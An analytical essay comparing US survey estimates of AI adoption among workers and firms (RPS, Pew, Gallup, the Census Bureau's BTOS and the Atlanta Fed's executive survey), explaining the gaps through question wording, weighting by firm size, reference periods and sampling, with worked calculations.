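To measure time saved, the economists ask people who used generative AI in the previous week to estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. In November 2024, a third of these users said an hour or less and a fifth said four hours or more. The economists divide each person's answer by the hours that person worked and count non-users as saving nothing.

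A saving of 2.2% comes to about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. Only 39.2% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, so those users saved about 2.2 hours each on average, assuming they work the same hours as other people. That is almost the same as in late 2024. The share of working time in which weekly users are assisted by AI has also barely changed, at about 16%. The growth in total time saved and total AI-assisted hours therefore seems to come almost entirely from there being more users, although the FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily.

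The time savings are probably the least reliable numbers in the RPS. Few people know how long a report would have taken them without help. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that the available answers run from less than one additional hour to more than four, so someone who lost an afternoon correcting a chatbot's mistakes can't report that AI slowed them down. This must raise the average, though nobody knows by how much.

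### A third survey of workers

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, repeated the RPS question word for word with different respondents. Their six surveys between December 2024 and March 2026 collected 25,146 responses, about 7,500 of them from people who used generative AI at work. They put adoption at the end of 2025 in the mid-to-high 30s, a few percentage points below the RPS's November figure of 40.7%.

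They describe their sample as a random draw from Dynata, a company that supplies survey respondents. A random draw from its panel represents the people who joined the panel, who may still differ from other workers. The weighting is also simpler than in the RPS, with only two levels of education and no adjustment for occupation. Unlike the RPS, the survey includes people over 65, which should lower the rate slightly.

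A more important difference may be the questions that come first. Hartley and colleagues ask whether people have heard of generative AI and then whether they have ever used it, and a "no" to either ends the survey. The RPS experiment showed that an opening question about awareness lowers the adoption rate. If the effect were the same here, a measured rate of 36%, for example, would become

36 × 88.4 / 79.6 ≈ 40%

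which is nearly identical to the RPS figure. The correction may not carry over so neatly. In the RPS a "no" spared people some questions, but panel members who expect to lose their payment when a survey ends early have a reason to say yes.

People who use generative AI report similar amounts of use in both surveys. About a third of users in Hartley and colleagues' survey said they used it five days a week, while 29% of RPS users had used it every workday in the previous week. The median user in Hartley and colleagues' survey spent five hours a week with it. RPS users averaged about 5.6 hours in a 40-hour week, if the 6.3% of all work hours spent using generative AI is divided among the 45.2% of workers who use it. A few very heavy users usually raise an average somewhat above the median, so these results are about as close as such rough measures could be expected to get.

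## Why does Pew count only about one worker in five?

Pew's 21% is low mainly because Pew asked workers how much of their work they did with AI and counted only those who answered "some" or more. Another 27% answered "not much". Counting them would raise Pew's rate to 48%, slightly above what Gallup had found a few weeks earlier.

### Pew's question and the answers

In September 2025, Pew Research Center told employed respondents that AI can collect data, make decisions and complete tasks in the workplace, and asked how much they had heard or read about this. For its main question, Pew then asked those who had heard at least a little to think of the tasks in their job and say "how much of your work is done with AI?"

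| Answer | Share of workers, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| All or most | 2% |
| Some | 19% |
| Not much | 27% |
| None | 38% |
| Not sure | 3% |
| Not asked, because they had heard nothing about AI in the workplace | 12% |

The shares are for 5,010 workers who had a single job or one they considered their main job, and they add up to 101% because of rounding.

Pew's article, *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job*, combines the answers "not much" and "none" into one figure of 65%. It later groups these workers with those who hadn't heard of AI in the workplace and describes them all as not currently using AI at work. A florist who answered "not much" because a chatbot writes the shop's newsletter would therefore count as a non-user.

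The 48% may include some workers who never use AI. Although "none" was also on the list, some people probably chose "not much" as a softer way of saying no, or because they weren't sure what their software does.

The phrase "done with AI" is ambiguous too. A journalist who has a chatbot check the grammar of every article could say that all of their work is done with AI, or hardly any of it, because they still do the reporting and writing. Fewer than 0.5% of workers answered "all", so most people probably took the phrase in the narrower sense.

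The opening question about awareness lowers the rate, but not by much. If the 12% who weren't asked the main question used AI as much as everyone else, Pew's rate would be about 24% (21 / 0.88). Even if all of them did some of their work with AI, the rate would be 33%, still well below Gallup's 50%.

Pew's choice of respondents probably doesn't explain its lower figure either. Like Gallup, Pew recruits its panel at random, according to SSRS's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job*.

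### Comparing Pew with Gallup

Pew asked workers how much of their work involved AI, while Gallup asked how often they used it. In August 2025, 45% of employees told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 23% at least a few times a week and 10% daily, according to *AI use grows across U.S. workplaces* (2025).

A physiotherapist who has a chatbot draft an exercise sheet two or three times a month counts as an AI user on Gallup's scale, under "a few times a month". But the sheets take only a few minutes of a month spent treating patients, so the physiotherapist could reasonably answer "not much" to Pew, which would then not count them as a user.

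Pew and Gallup found nearly the same share of workers who don't use AI at work at all. In Pew's survey, 38% of workers answered "none" and another 12% had heard nothing about AI in the workplace, for a total of 50%. In Gallup's survey for the fourth quarter of 2025, 49% of employees answered "never". Pew and Gallup seem to differ mainly in how they classify people who use AI only a little.

Pew's 21% is also close to Gallup's 23% for frequent use, but the two questions may count different people. A receptionist who has a chatbot reword one message every morning is a daily user for Gallup but could answer "not much" to Pew. A consultant who writes two long reports a year, both with a lot of help from AI, could answer "some" to Pew but would be only an occasional user for Gallup. The totals would still be 21% and 23% if, for example, 15% of workers met both definitions, 6% met only Pew's and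 8% met only Gallup's.

The RPS suggests how many regular users Pew might leave out. In November 2025, 35% of workers in the RPS had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. Even if all of Pew's 21% were weekly users, the other 14% of workers, or two fifths of weekly users, would have had to give Pew a lower answer than "some". This estimate would be too high if the RPS's opt-in panel overrepresents AI users. But it is plausible, because generative AI assisted weekly users for only about 16% of their working time on average, which some people would call "some" of their work and others "not much".

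### Pew's newer question about chatbots

Pew does not appear to have published a newer result for its "how much of your work" question. In February 2026 it asked a different question about AI at work, in *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), and 38% of workers said they used AI chatbots for tasks at work. Another 22% used chatbots but not for work, and 40% didn't use them at all.

Pew's rate rose from 21% to 38% in five months mostly because its question changed. The RPS rate rose by about six points over roughly the same period. If growth in AI use added as much to Pew's rate, the other 11 points would come from asking whether people "ever" used a chatbot for work instead of how much of their work they did with AI.

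Pew ran this survey from February 17 to 23, partly overlapping with the Gallup survey that found 50%. The 12-point gap between them is far too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error for Pew's 3,038 workers is only about ±2 points. But Pew asked only about chatbots, while Gallup also counts other AI tools.

If anything, Pew seems to find more chatbot users than Gallup. Gallup's figures imply that about 31% of all employees used chatbots or virtual assistants at work in February 2026, assuming that a little over six in ten AI users still named them, as in 2025. Pew's figure was 38%. The seven-point difference may not be real, because people may forget a tool when choosing from a list but remember it when asked about it directly. Still, these figures give little reason to think that Pew's panel has too few AI users.

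A March 2026 poll also produced a figure of one half, which is easy to confuse with these results. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that half of employed people who had used AI in the past week used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. This is a share of recent AI users, not of all workers. The other half may also use AI at work, but less than for personal tasks.

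### Rates from other household surveys

Other household surveys give rates from 25%, in the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025*, to 55%, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Rates in between come from the *AI Adoption Report* (2025) by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and from *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults.

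| Source | Date | Who counts as a user | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | October 2025 | Used generative AI for their job in the previous month | 25% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Ever uses chatbots for tasks at work | 38% |
| Lazer and colleagues | Summer 2026 | Uses AI for work at least once a month | 45% |
| NORC | August 2025 | Uses AI at their workplace at least occasionally | 50% |
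| U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | Has used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks | 55% |

The list of tasks probably helps explain the Census Bureau's high rate. Only 37% of workers reported the most common use, searching for information or technical help. Someone who says no to that may still remember at a later item that they once had a chatbot summarise a document. The survey's definition of AI was also broad, and its examples included machine learning and voice recognition.

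The 55% also includes people who hadn't used AI recently. Gallup's February 2026 rate would have been about the same if Gallup had counted people who used AI once a year or less.

The U.S. Census Bureau then asked the people who had used AI at work how often they had used it in the previous week. Among these users, 24% had used it every day, 46% on at least one day but not every day, and 30% not at all. As shares of all workers, this gives:

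- daily use: 0.24 × 55 ≈ 13%
- any use in the previous week: 0.70 × 55 ≈ 39%

Gallup also found that 13% of workers used AI daily in February. The RPS rate for use in the previous week was 35% in November and 39% in May. So the three surveys found similar rates of regular use. Their rates for any use in early 2026 differed more, at 55%, 50% and 43%, mostly because of people who seldom use AI.

The RPS figures for time saved have a weakness because respondents cannot report that AI slowed them down. The same Census Bureau survey did offer that answer, and only 3% of people who had used AI at work in the previous week chose it. Another 10% said AI had saved them no time. Leaving out that answer therefore probably raises the RPS average only slightly, unless people are bad at noticing when AI slows them down.

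In an earlier round of the Census Bureau's survey, in June 2025, 20.9% of adults said someone in their household had used AI as an assistant for work in the past two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). This figure is close to Pew's 21% only by coincidence, because it covers all adults, including retired people, and counts respondents whose spouse uses AI at work. The difference between 20.9% and the later 55% therefore doesn't measure growth.

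NORC put daily use at 22%, compared with Gallup's 10% in the same month. Sampling error can't explain the gap. NORC describes its sample as 1,121 adults. If about 60% of them had jobs and only they answered the workplace question, the margin on the 22% would be roughly ±4 points, assuming weighting reduced precision as much as it did in Gallup's survey.

The answer options might explain the gap between NORC and Gallup. NORC's were "daily", "weekly", "occasionally" and "never", so someone who used AI four days a week had to choose between "daily" and "weekly", and "daily" is closer. Gallup offered "a few times a week". If most people in this position told NORC "daily", its 22% is better compared with Gallup's 23% for frequent use, and the gap disappears.

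The Federal Reserve result is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Anyone who uses AI a few times a week has also used it in the past month, so a monthly rate should be higher than Gallup's rate for frequent use. But the Federal Reserve's monthly rate was 25% in October 2025, and Gallup's rate for frequent use was 26% that quarter. Lazer and colleagues also measured monthly use and found 45% in summer 2026. The RPS rate rose by only about five points between November and May, so growth probably accounts for no more than about a quarter of the 20-point gap.

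The Federal Reserve tells respondents to leave out AI results in search engines, which may explain part of the gap. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% used chatbots. A survey could find many more users if respondents can count those summaries as AI use. But nobody has measured how many workers use AI at work only by reading them, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

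### The proposal to add AI questions to the Current Population Survey

The Current Population Survey (CPS) had no questions about AI as of mid-2026, according to Goldschlag, although it asked workers about computers as early as 1984. Goldschlag recommends adding supplementary questions to the CPS about AI use at work and at home.

In a spring letter published by the Office of Senator Young, a group of senators had similarly asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to consider CPS supplements on AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) then proposed wording for three monthly questions and a longer annual supplement.

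The first monthly question would ask whether people had used generative AI for work in the past month, and the others how often they had used it and whether their employer provided it. The annual supplement would use the RPS question, "Do you use generative AI for your job?" The CPS would then produce one adoption rate with a reference period like the Federal Reserve's and another with the RPS wording. Comparing the two would show how much of the gap between the Federal Reserve and RPS estimates comes from wording.

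The proposed frequency question also has flaws. Its answers are "daily", "a few times a week", "a few times a month" and "once or less", so people who use AI once a week would have no accurate answer. Gallup's survey has the same gap. Only people who had said they used AI in the past month would get the question, so the "or less" in the last answer could not truthfully apply to any of them.

The CPS would offer a large sample and a direct link between AI use and official data on jobs and pay. But one person often answers for a whole household, and may not know whether their spouse uses a chatbot at work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also reports that response rates have declined and that the sample of 60,000 eligible households is no larger than in 1981, although the population has grown by 61% since then.

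The Bureau does not appear to have decided to add AI questions to the CPS. The closest it has come so far is a plan to add them to the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe how they spent a 24-hour period. In July 2026 the Bureau asked for public comments on that plan in *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Artificial Intelligence (AI) Questions* (2026). FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported that the questions would run for two years from January 2027 but still needed clearance from the White House budget office.

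If the plan goes ahead, researchers could compare people's AI use with a record of their working day, instead of asking them to judge whether AI does "some" of their work or "not much". But a one-day diary will miss most occasional users. Someone who uses AI at work on two days a month has about a one-in-fifteen chance of using it on the day they describe.

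## Why did the Census Bureau count only about one firm in five?

The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. The rate was low partly because most American firms are tiny. About 57% have fewer than five employees, according to Allen, and each of them counts as much as a supermarket chain in the Bureau's firm-weighted rate. The Bureau also asks only about the previous two weeks, and it asks one general question rather than listing technologies or tasks. Until November 2025 its question was narrower, and the rate was about 10%.

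### How the Business Trends and Outlook Survey works

The BTOS covers businesses with employees in every industry except farming. The Bureau divides its list of 1.2 million businesses into six panels of about 200,000, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). It surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business gets the survey every 12 weeks for a year. This lets the Bureau publish a new adoption rate every two weeks without surveying any business more than four or five times.

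About 20,000 businesses respond in each round. For an AI-use rate of 18%, the margin of error would be about ±0.5 percentage points for a simple random sample, or ±0.75 if weighting reduces precision as much as it does in Gallup's survey. The low response rate is a bigger concern than the sample size.

Consecutive survey rounds go to different businesses, so the rate can move even if no business changes what it does. In Kent Applied's table of the results, adoption fell from 18.9% in the two weeks ending January 25, 2026 to 17.5% in the next two, a drop equivalent to about one in 13 AI-using firms giving up AI. But the businesses in the second round had a rate of 17.3% when the Bureau last surveyed them, 12 weeks earlier, so adoption among them had risen slightly.

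The U.S. Census Bureau tells each business to answer the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) for all its American locations together. A chain of 300 shops counts once, and it counts as an adopter even if only its head office uses AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, describes the newest rate, 25.0% for the two weeks ending November 1, 2026, as a share of "establishments" and of American workplaces, but it is a share of firms. The share of workplaces that belong to an AI-using firm is probably higher, because firms with many locations tend to be large and large firms use AI the most.

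Willison charts adoption by firm size, averaging six rounds so that every panel counts once. By early October 2026, the rate was 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% among those with 100 to 249, and between 21% and 28% in every smaller size group. The largest firms barely affect the national rate because they are 0.9% of all firms. If all of them had used AI, the national rate would have been about half a point higher (0.9 × 0.593).

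The averaging is necessary because so few large firms answer. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 2.2% of responses, or about 440 in a typical round. At a rate of 40%, the margin of error would be nearly ±5 points even for a simple random sample. A fall of two or three points from one round to the next is therefore weak evidence of a real change among large firms.

AI use also varies by industry. In spring 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. Gallup also found far more AI use in finance than in retail, but its rates for employees were about twice the Census Bureau's rates for firms.

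The Bureau keeps businesses that answer "do not know" in the total, which lowers the rate a little. Excluding those businesses, which were 10 or 11% of respondents, would have raised the rate from 18% to about 20% (18 / 0.895). Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* that an older Census survey of business technology left these answers out, so even the Bureau's own adoption rates from the two surveys aren't directly comparable.

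### The question about "producing goods or services"

The Bureau began asking about AI in September 2023, when 3.7% of firms said they had used it "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. Allen explains that the Bureau chose this narrow wording to capture significant uses of AI. The Bureau later gave drafting emails as an example of the simple tasks it had meant to leave out.

A business could easily use AI and still answer no. A builder who used AI to screen job applicants and check invoices, but not to build houses, would have been right to say no. A law firm or a charity might have said no because it didn't think of itself as producing anything, even if its staff used AI in their main work. Dinlersoz and colleagues warn more generally that respondents who misunderstand a question about a new technology may report minor use as no use.

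The Bureau prepared a broader set of questions in 2025 and tested them in two rounds of cognitive tests, which ended on June 20, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request*. In a cognitive test, interviewers ask a small number of respondents how they understood a question and arrived at their answers. From November 17, 2025, the main question asked whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions". It still covered a two-week period and gave the same examples of AI, such as machine learning and voice recognition.

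| Period | Wording | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| February 2024 | Producing goods or services | 5.4% |
| First quarter of 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 7% |
| October 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 10% |
| Two weeks to November 16, 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Two weeks to May 3, 2026 | Any business function | 19.5% |
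| Two weeks to October 4, 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| Two weeks to November 1, 2026 | Any business function, with AI renamed "Super Intelligence" | 25.0% |

The November change works as a natural experiment because it altered the question's wording and left most other things the same. Adoption had been rising by about a third of a percentage point a month, so growth between the last old question and the first new one explains less than one point of the seven-point increase. The wording seems to account for the rest.

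The Bureau switched every business to the new question at once, so there was no control group still answering the old one. On the same day, it also added a long supplement about AI, which raised the time needed to fill in the questionnaire from about nine minutes to 20. The introduction told respondents that there would be questions about AI, and some businesses with no interest in the subject may have given up at that point, which would have raised the measured rate of AI use.

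The Bureau dropped the supplement in February 2026. If the supplement had caused much of the jump, the rate should have fallen afterward. Instead, over the next six rounds, the panels' rates averaged about one point higher than they had 12 weeks earlier, with the supplement. Growth in AI use could have offset a small drop, but it would have had to be very fast to offset a drop of several points.

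The increases by industry also fit the idea that the old wording missed office work. Allen reports that the rate rose by 7.5 points in manufacturing, or 159%, and by 10.6 points in professional services, or 47%. These figures imply that manufacturing rose from under 5% to about 12%, and professional services from about 23% to 33%. A furniture maker that uses AI for its catalogue and accounts, but not on the factory floor, would count as an adopter only under the new wording. A consultancy that writes its reports with AI could have answered yes under the old wording too, because it was using AI to produce a service.

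The Bureau's rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, then rose faster, to about a quarter of firms by November. Lichtenberg reports that 28.2% expected to be using AI within six months. That must be a share of all firms, including most current users, because the Bureau asks every firm about the next six months.

### What firms use AI for

The supplement ran from November 17, 2025 to February 8, 2026, long enough to reach each of the six panels once. Around 10% of businesses responded, for a total of about 117,000 responses. The Bureau had run an AI supplement two years before, which listed 17 AI technologies and applications. This time it listed 15 business functions, including human resources, customer service, legal work and distribution, and asked whether the business had used AI in each over the last six months. Producing goods and providing services were separate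 items on the list.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 52% of AI-using firms used AI in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Firms were least likely to use AI in functions such as distribution, production and sourcing. If the percentages apply to the 18% of firms that counted as adopters in those months, about 9% of all firms used AI in sales and marketing.

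These results help explain why two or three words in the main question mattered so much. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. A dental practice that used AI only to write advertisements and plan a second branch would have reported two functions in the supplement but no AI use under the old wording.

The supplement and the main question are hard to compare because the supplement's six-month period includes seasonal users whom the main question can miss. The St. Louis Fed notes that measured adoption was higher on questions in both supplements than on the main question. But those questions covered a longer period and also gave respondents a list to prompt their memory, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

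### What European firms suggest about the American rate

The economists behind the RPS and two colleagues based in Germany describe a different test in the article for the St. Louis Fed. They used a European survey of firms to estimate what the Bureau would have found if it had asked about every use of AI from the start.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, coordinates the survey across 32 countries. Firms see a list of eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, and count as users if they use any of them for any business purpose. Of the EU firms that used AI, 35% used it in marketing and sales, 31% in organising business processes, 23% in accounting and controlling, and 21% in production.

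On average, the rate for any purpose was about five times the rate for production, and countries that were high on one measure tended to be high on the other. The economists applied this relationship to the United States. In the first quarter of 2025, about 7% of American firms said they used AI in producing goods or services, from which the economists predicted a rate of 34% for any purpose. When the Bureau broadened its question that November, it measured a rate of 17%.

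The real shortfall is larger, because the 34% prediction is based on AI use in early 2025 and the measured 17% comes from much later in the year. The economists mention in a note that the October 2025 rate of about 10% would have given a prediction of 45.4%. That is 28 points above the measured 17.3%. The broader wording did raise the American rate, as the European data suggested, but the predicted rise was several times too large.

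One possible reason for the gap is that Eurostat's survey leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, while the BTOS includes them, but the economists find that leaving these firms out of the American data makes little difference. Willison's more recent figures support this, since firms with one to four employees had a slightly higher rate of AI use than those with 10 to 19.

Their other explanation is that firms recall more uses of AI when they see a list of eight technologies than when they answer a general question. A hotel manager might not think of the booking website's chat window as AI until "natural language generation" appears on a list. This is plausible, and the higher rates in the Bureau's supplements support it, but the list probably doesn't explain all 28 points. Even in the supplement where the Bureau asked about employees' own use of AI over six months, only 23% of firms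 said yes.

The two-week period probably lowered the Bureau's rate by a few percentage points at most. In the November 2025 RPS, 86% of workers who used generative AI for their job had used it in the previous week. If the same share of AI-using firms had used it in the previous two weeks, removing the time limit would have raised the Bureau's rate from 17.3% to about 20% (17.3 / 0.86). The effect should be smaller for firms with many users, because at least one user is likely to have used AI in any two-week period.

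Allen suggests that businesses that had seen the old question, which was about major uses of AI, may have read the new one the same way. This could have lowered the first results after the change, when the sample still included many of them. The Bureau replaces its sample every year, so most of those businesses should have left by late 2026. If Allen is right, some of the growth measured in 2026 came from newer respondents who understood the question more broadly.

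All these explanations assume that the prediction was roughly correct and the BTOS missed many AI users, but the prediction itself may be wrong. European firms could report AI use in marketing and accounting separately, so they had little reason to count either as production. American firms had only one question to answer. An estate agent that used AI to write property listings might well have answered yes, because listings are part of the service it sells. Answers like this would make the American production rate too high for the European relationship to apply.

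If 21% of American firms using AI used it in production, as in Europe, and 17.3% of all firms were users, then about 3.6% of firms should have said yes to the old question, but about 10% did. If the other six or so points came from firms that counted marketing, administration or other work as part of producing a service, that would account for the whole gap without any hidden adopters.

The relationship is also less certain for a country with as much AI use in production as the United States. Only Austria and Sweden were above the US rate of 7%, so there are few countries to compare at that level, and there may be none at 10%. The first prediction is about 4.9 times the production rate and the second about 4.5 times, as if the economists had fitted a line through the European countries and extended it, rather than using a fixed multiple. If so, a small error in the line's slope would affect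 predictions most at its far end.

The European comparison is good evidence that a question about production misses most business use of AI, but 34% is a poor estimate of how many American firms used it. The Bureau's supplement could provide a better test, because American firms chose from a single list of production, services and 13 other functions. The jump in November implies that about 58% of AI-using firms had reported using it to produce goods or services (10 / 17.3). If far fewer than 58% of AI users chose production or services in the supplement, many firms must have been reading the old question broadly.

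### What the Bureau lost by changing the question

The strongest reason to keep the old wording was that it had produced a continuous record since September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. Dinlersoz and colleagues, who include several of the Census researchers behind the AI questions, stress that researchers need repeated measurements to study the causes and consequences of new technology. A flawed question can still be used to measure growth if its flaws stay the same. Under the old wording, measured adoption rose from under 4% to about 10% by November 2025, and nobody can say what that wording would have shown since.

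Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 (17.3 / 10) would make the two series match nationally, but not in individual industries. The factor is nearly 2.6 for manufacturing and about 1.5 for professional services. It may also have been smaller in 2023, before many offices had chatbots, if firms then had fewer of the AI uses outside production that the old question missed.

Keeping the old question also had drawbacks. Several early papers took the Bureau's low rates as a sign that AI was spreading slowly among firms, and tried to explain why use was so much higher among workers. The St. Louis Fed's economists think the question's wording caused most of this gap. If the Bureau had kept the question longer, there would have been more of this research, and the survey would have missed more AI use in marketing and administration.

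The Bureau could have avoided most of the loss by asking both questions for a while. Suppose it had sent the old wording to a random half of one panel and the new wording to the other half. With 10,000 answers to each, and rates of 10% and 17%, the margin of error on the difference would have been

1.96 × √((0.10 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.83) / 10,000) ≈ 0.009, or ±0.9 points.

It would still be only about ±1.3 points after allowing for uneven weights. Doing the same with all six panels would have taken 12 weeks and probably given usable factors for the larger industries too.

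The Bureau may have broken the series again within a year when it renamed AI "Super Intelligence" and gave more concrete examples, including generative tools for marketing and virtual agents for customer service. The adoption rate went from 24.6% in the last round before the change to 24.2% and then 25.0% in the next two rounds. Willison points out that the businesses in those two rounds had last answered 12 weeks earlier, when the question still used the term AI. Their rates had risen by 2.4 and 2.6 points since then, compared with 12-week rises of 1.8 to 3.2 points in the previous six rounds. The new wording therefore had little visible effect on the adoption rate, although the clearer examples may have brought in about as many businesses as the unfamiliar name put off.

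## Why do executives report 78%?

An estimated 78% of workers are employed by firms that, according to someone senior there, use at least one of seven AI technologies. The Census Bureau's 18% is a share of firms. Weighting both surveys by employment closes only about a quarter of the 60-point gap between them. Most of the rest seems to come from differences in the questions, because executives could count much smaller uses of AI. Some may also come from the kind of executive who joins a Federal Reserve panel.

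### The AI questions in the Survey of Business Uncertainty

The Atlanta Fed uses the SBU to ask executives each month how they expect their firms' sales and employment to change over the next year, and how certain they are. The survey covers every industry except agriculture and government, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Survey of Business Uncertainty*. Yotzov and colleagues report that about 70% of respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers.

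Each month the Atlanta Fed usually adds at least one question on a topical subject, and in November 2025 the subject was AI. The executives had joined the panel to answer questions about their business in general, so an interest in AI is unlikely to have drawn them in. The 1,032 who answered saw this list and ticked every technology that their business "currently" used:

- data processing using machine learning
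- image processing using machine learning
- text generation using large language models
- visual content creation
- robotics
- autonomous vehicles
- other

A firm counted as an adopter if its executive ticked at least one box. A bakery that used AI only to make pictures of its cakes would count the same as a bank that used AI in every department.

When every responding firm counts equally, 69.4% used at least one AI technology and 46.4% used language models to generate text. Weighting by employment raises these rates to 78% and 54%. Large firms make up a much bigger share of the Atlanta Fed's sample than of the economy, so 69.4% isn't the share of all American firms that use AI. In Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees gave 27.4% of the responses, about 30 times their share of American firms.

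### How employment weighting works

An employment-weighted rate is the sum of each size group's adoption rate multiplied by its share of employment. The table shows this calculation using the U.S. Census Bureau's BTOS rates for the two weeks ending May 3, 2026, and Allen's figures for the sizes of American firms. The last two columns show how many percentage points each group adds to the national rate.

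| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | AI use | Added to firm-weighted rate | Added to employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 19% | 18.1 | 5.1 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 26% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% | 0.3 | 20.8 |
| All firms | 100% | 100% | | about 20% | about 31% |

The rates for the two smaller groups are estimates. The 26% is about halfway between the rates for the neighbouring groups, and the 19% is roughly the rate among the smallest firms that would make the total match the published national rate of 19.8%.

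The largest firms add only a third of a point to the firm-weighted rate but almost 21 points to the employment-weighted one. The smallest firms account for nearly all of the firm-weighted rate but about a sixth of the employment-weighted one.

In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Census researchers report rates of 18% and 32%. That gap is a little wider than the table's, probably because the table treats all firms with 250 or more employees alike. Weighting each firm by its number of employees makes a retailer with 100,000 workers count 400 times as much as a manufacturer with 250, and the biggest firms seem to use AI the most.

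### How much of the gap firm size explains

The mix of firm sizes accounts for only about a quarter of the 60-point gap between the BTOS and the SBU, since weighting by employment adds 14 points. Allen, however, considers the mix a likely main cause.

No other weighting by firm size could add much more. The BTOS rate is 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, less than half of 78%. Weighting these firms by employment might add a few points. Even among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, where AI use is highest, the Census researchers found employment-weighted rates of only 60 to 70%.

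Working from the executives' answers gives nearly the same result. Suppose that every firm with fewer than 250 employees has the same chance of using AI, s, and every larger firm has the chance L. The two published SBU rates then give two equations, one using each group's share of the responses and the other its share of employment:

0.726s + 0.274L = 69.4

0.438s + 0.562L = 78

The solution is about 61% for the smaller firms and 91% for the larger ones. More than 99% of American firms are in the smaller group, so a firm-weighted SBU rate would also be about 61%. Removing the employment weights therefore lowers the executives' figure by 17 points, but it is still more than three times the BTOS rate.

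The result depends somewhat on assuming that all the smaller firms have the same rate. If firms with 100 to 249 employees had a rate of 75%, for example, the rate for firms below that size would be about 56%. That is still far above any rate the BTOS found for small firms.

The same calculation for language models gives about 39% for the smaller firms and 66% for the larger ones. So the executives' firm-weighted rate for language models alone would be about twice the BTOS rate for all AI.

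### The technology list and the time period

In its supplement to the BTOS, the Census Bureau asked about employees' use of AI for tasks such as writing emails. The employment-weighted rate was 41%, which makes it possible to split the gap further.

| Measure, late 2025 to early 2026 | Rate | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS, any business function, firm-weighted | 18% | |
| BTOS, the same answers, employment-weighted | 32% | 14 |
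| BTOS supplement, employees' use of AI for tasks, employment-weighted | 41% | 9 |
| SBU, text generation with language models, employment-weighted | 54% | 13 |
| SBU, any of seven technologies, employment-weighted | 78% | 24 |

The gap between the supplement and the SBU would be wider than 13 points if both figures covered the same kinds of AI. The supplement's question covered every kind, while the SBU's 54% covers only text generation.

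Few firms ticked robotics or autonomous vehicles, so including them doesn't seem to be the main reason for the last step, even though many people wouldn't call a welding robot AI. Across the American survey and similar ones in Britain, Germany and Australia, an average of 9% of firms used robotics and 3% used autonomous vehicles. Leaving out both technologies would lower the average rate by at most 12 points, even if none of those firms used anything else on the list. The Census Bureau would also count the other items as AI, and its question gives machine learning as an example.

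The list probably matters more as a reminder of AI uses that executives would otherwise overlook, as Eurostat's list may be for European firms. Older Census surveys give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that fewer than 6% of firms used any of the five AI-related technologies listed in a 2018 survey, which included automated guided vehicles. The next year's survey asked about AI directly, and about 3% of firms said they used it.

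If a list also doubled today's employment-weighted BTOS rate, the rate would rise from 32% to 64% and most of the remaining gap would disappear. But this estimate relies on a single comparison, and the ratio may not hold now that AI is common. The two surveys may also have measured different things. Dinlersoz and colleagues point out that some early voice recognition worked by fixed rules and wouldn't count as AI today, so the 2018 list may have covered more than AI.

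The reference period explains less. The SBU question has no time limit, while the BTOS question has a two-week limit. Removing that limit would probably raise the BTOS's employment-weighted rate by no more than five points, from 32% to about 37%. This estimate uses the same adjustment as for the firm-weighted rate (32 / 0.86).

### When does a firm count as using AI?

If each worker independently had a one-in-ten chance of using AI, a 50-person firm would have a 99.5% chance of having at least one user (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Firms with 50 or more employees account for 73.5% of employment. If a single user made a firm an adopter, the employment-weighted adoption rate would be at least about 73%, and smaller firms would need to add only about five points to reach 78%.

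By that standard, the executives' figure is not surprisingly high and may even be too low, since about 9% of the larger firms in the SBU apparently used none of the seven technologies. The BTOS rate of 37% for large firms is implausibly low as the share with at least one AI user. Most of the people who answered for those firms must have had more substantial use in mind, or not known what their colleagues were doing.

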